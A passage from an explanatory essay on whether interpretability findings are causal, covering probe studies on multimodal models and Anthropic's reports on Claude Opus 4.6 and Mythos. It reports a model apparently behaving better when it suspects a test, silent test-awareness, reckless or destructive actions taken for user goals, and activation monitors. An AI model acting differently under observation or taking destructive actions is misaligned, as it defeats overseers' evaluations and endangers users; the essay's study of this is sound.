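*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes the question of whether different methods converge on equivalent features from the question of whether any of them has found the true ones. It suggests that the first question may be easier to answer.

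### One agreement confirmed and another not

Agreement between methods with different assumptions can be a good guide to where to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images, using two probes to tell two kinds of text task apart. One probe could use all 4,096 values in a layer. The other could use only a single direction that the researchers had chosen in advance, which assumes much more about how the model stores the difference.

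Both probes worked perfectly at layer 5. Changing the activations along the chosen direction also had a larger effect there than at any other single layer. This result supported the claim that the model uses this direction at layer 5.

But the probes alone could not have identified layer 5. The unrestricted probe succeeded at every layer, probably because the tasks contained different words, such as "true" and "false". The single-direction probe narrowed the search only to the range from the input to layer 15.

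In BAGEL, another model for text and images, the probe signal was strongest in particular layers of the path the model uses to understand its input. That looks like better evidence of a specific location, but here changing the activations along the single direction had no detectable effect. The probe result therefore failed to predict the result of the intervention, though the model might still use the information through a combination of several directions.

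### Reading a developer's report

AI companies have begun to use several interpretability tools to assess new models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's 2026 public report on the model's abilities and risks, lists sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and activation oracles. Attribution graphs trace how a model's components contribute to an output, and activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations.

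In the card, Anthropic examines whether the model behaves better because it realises that it is being tested, using an experiment that the blogger thezvi quotes and discusses in *Claude Opus 4.6*. When the researchers suppressed activations associated with awareness of being tested, the model cooperated somewhat more often with harmful instructions and misuse, while results on other tests changed little. This is direct evidence that something in those activations affects how the model responds to harmful requests.

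The evidence for a particular interpretation is weaker. Anthropic says the result is some evidence that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than its tests indicate. But it also says suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same safeguard would work in real use. Thezvi thinks it should be fairly easy to test which is right. He also notes that the suppression made the model talk less about being tested but, with some qualification, had little effect on its unspoken awareness. If so, the intervention may have changed something other than what it was labelled as changing.

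Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that turns activations into readable text. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, such as deleting important files, the text showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, although Claude never said so. On a popular set of programming problems, the figure was 26%. These percentages come from readings of activations and don't show how often a suspicion changed what Claude did.

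Anthropic also reports that independent methods corroborated this tool's findings in the audit of Opus 4.6. That makes a simple fault in the tool less likely, but if the other methods also only read activations, they could rely on the same assumption that failed in the toy network.

The claims about Opus 4.6 can be sorted as follows:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Certain activations affect cooperation with harmful requests | Intervention |
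| The model will misbehave more in real use because it won't suspect a test | Partial support from the intervention, which also fits another explanation |
| The model sometimes suspects a test without saying so | Agreement between readings |
| Those unspoken suspicions change its behaviour | Not established by the readings |

Anthropic's later models raise similar questions. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the company's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, lists components with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". It says Anthropic used gradients to pick out components that mattered causally. This is better than relying on activations alone. In the toy network, the gradient for B would be zero, so the method would correctly ignore B. But a gradient only estimates the effect of a very small change, and it doesn't test whether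 a component's label is right.

The system card for Mythos 5 makes the stronger claim that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. Finding the same "transgression" signal with several tools would be evidence that the information is present in the model. To test whether the signal influences the model's choices, researchers could strengthen or suppress it and see whether destructive actions became more or less common.

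Some uses, such as monitoring, need less evidence. *Section 4b*, another part of the outside summary, covers how Anthropic used internal activations to monitor Mythos Preview during training. A monitor can work even if the model never uses the signal being monitored, as long as that signal reliably accompanies the behaviour. In the toy network, B would be a perfect alarm for harsh words until further training changed A's role without changing B. Anthropic would therefore need to keep checking its monitor against the model's behaviour.
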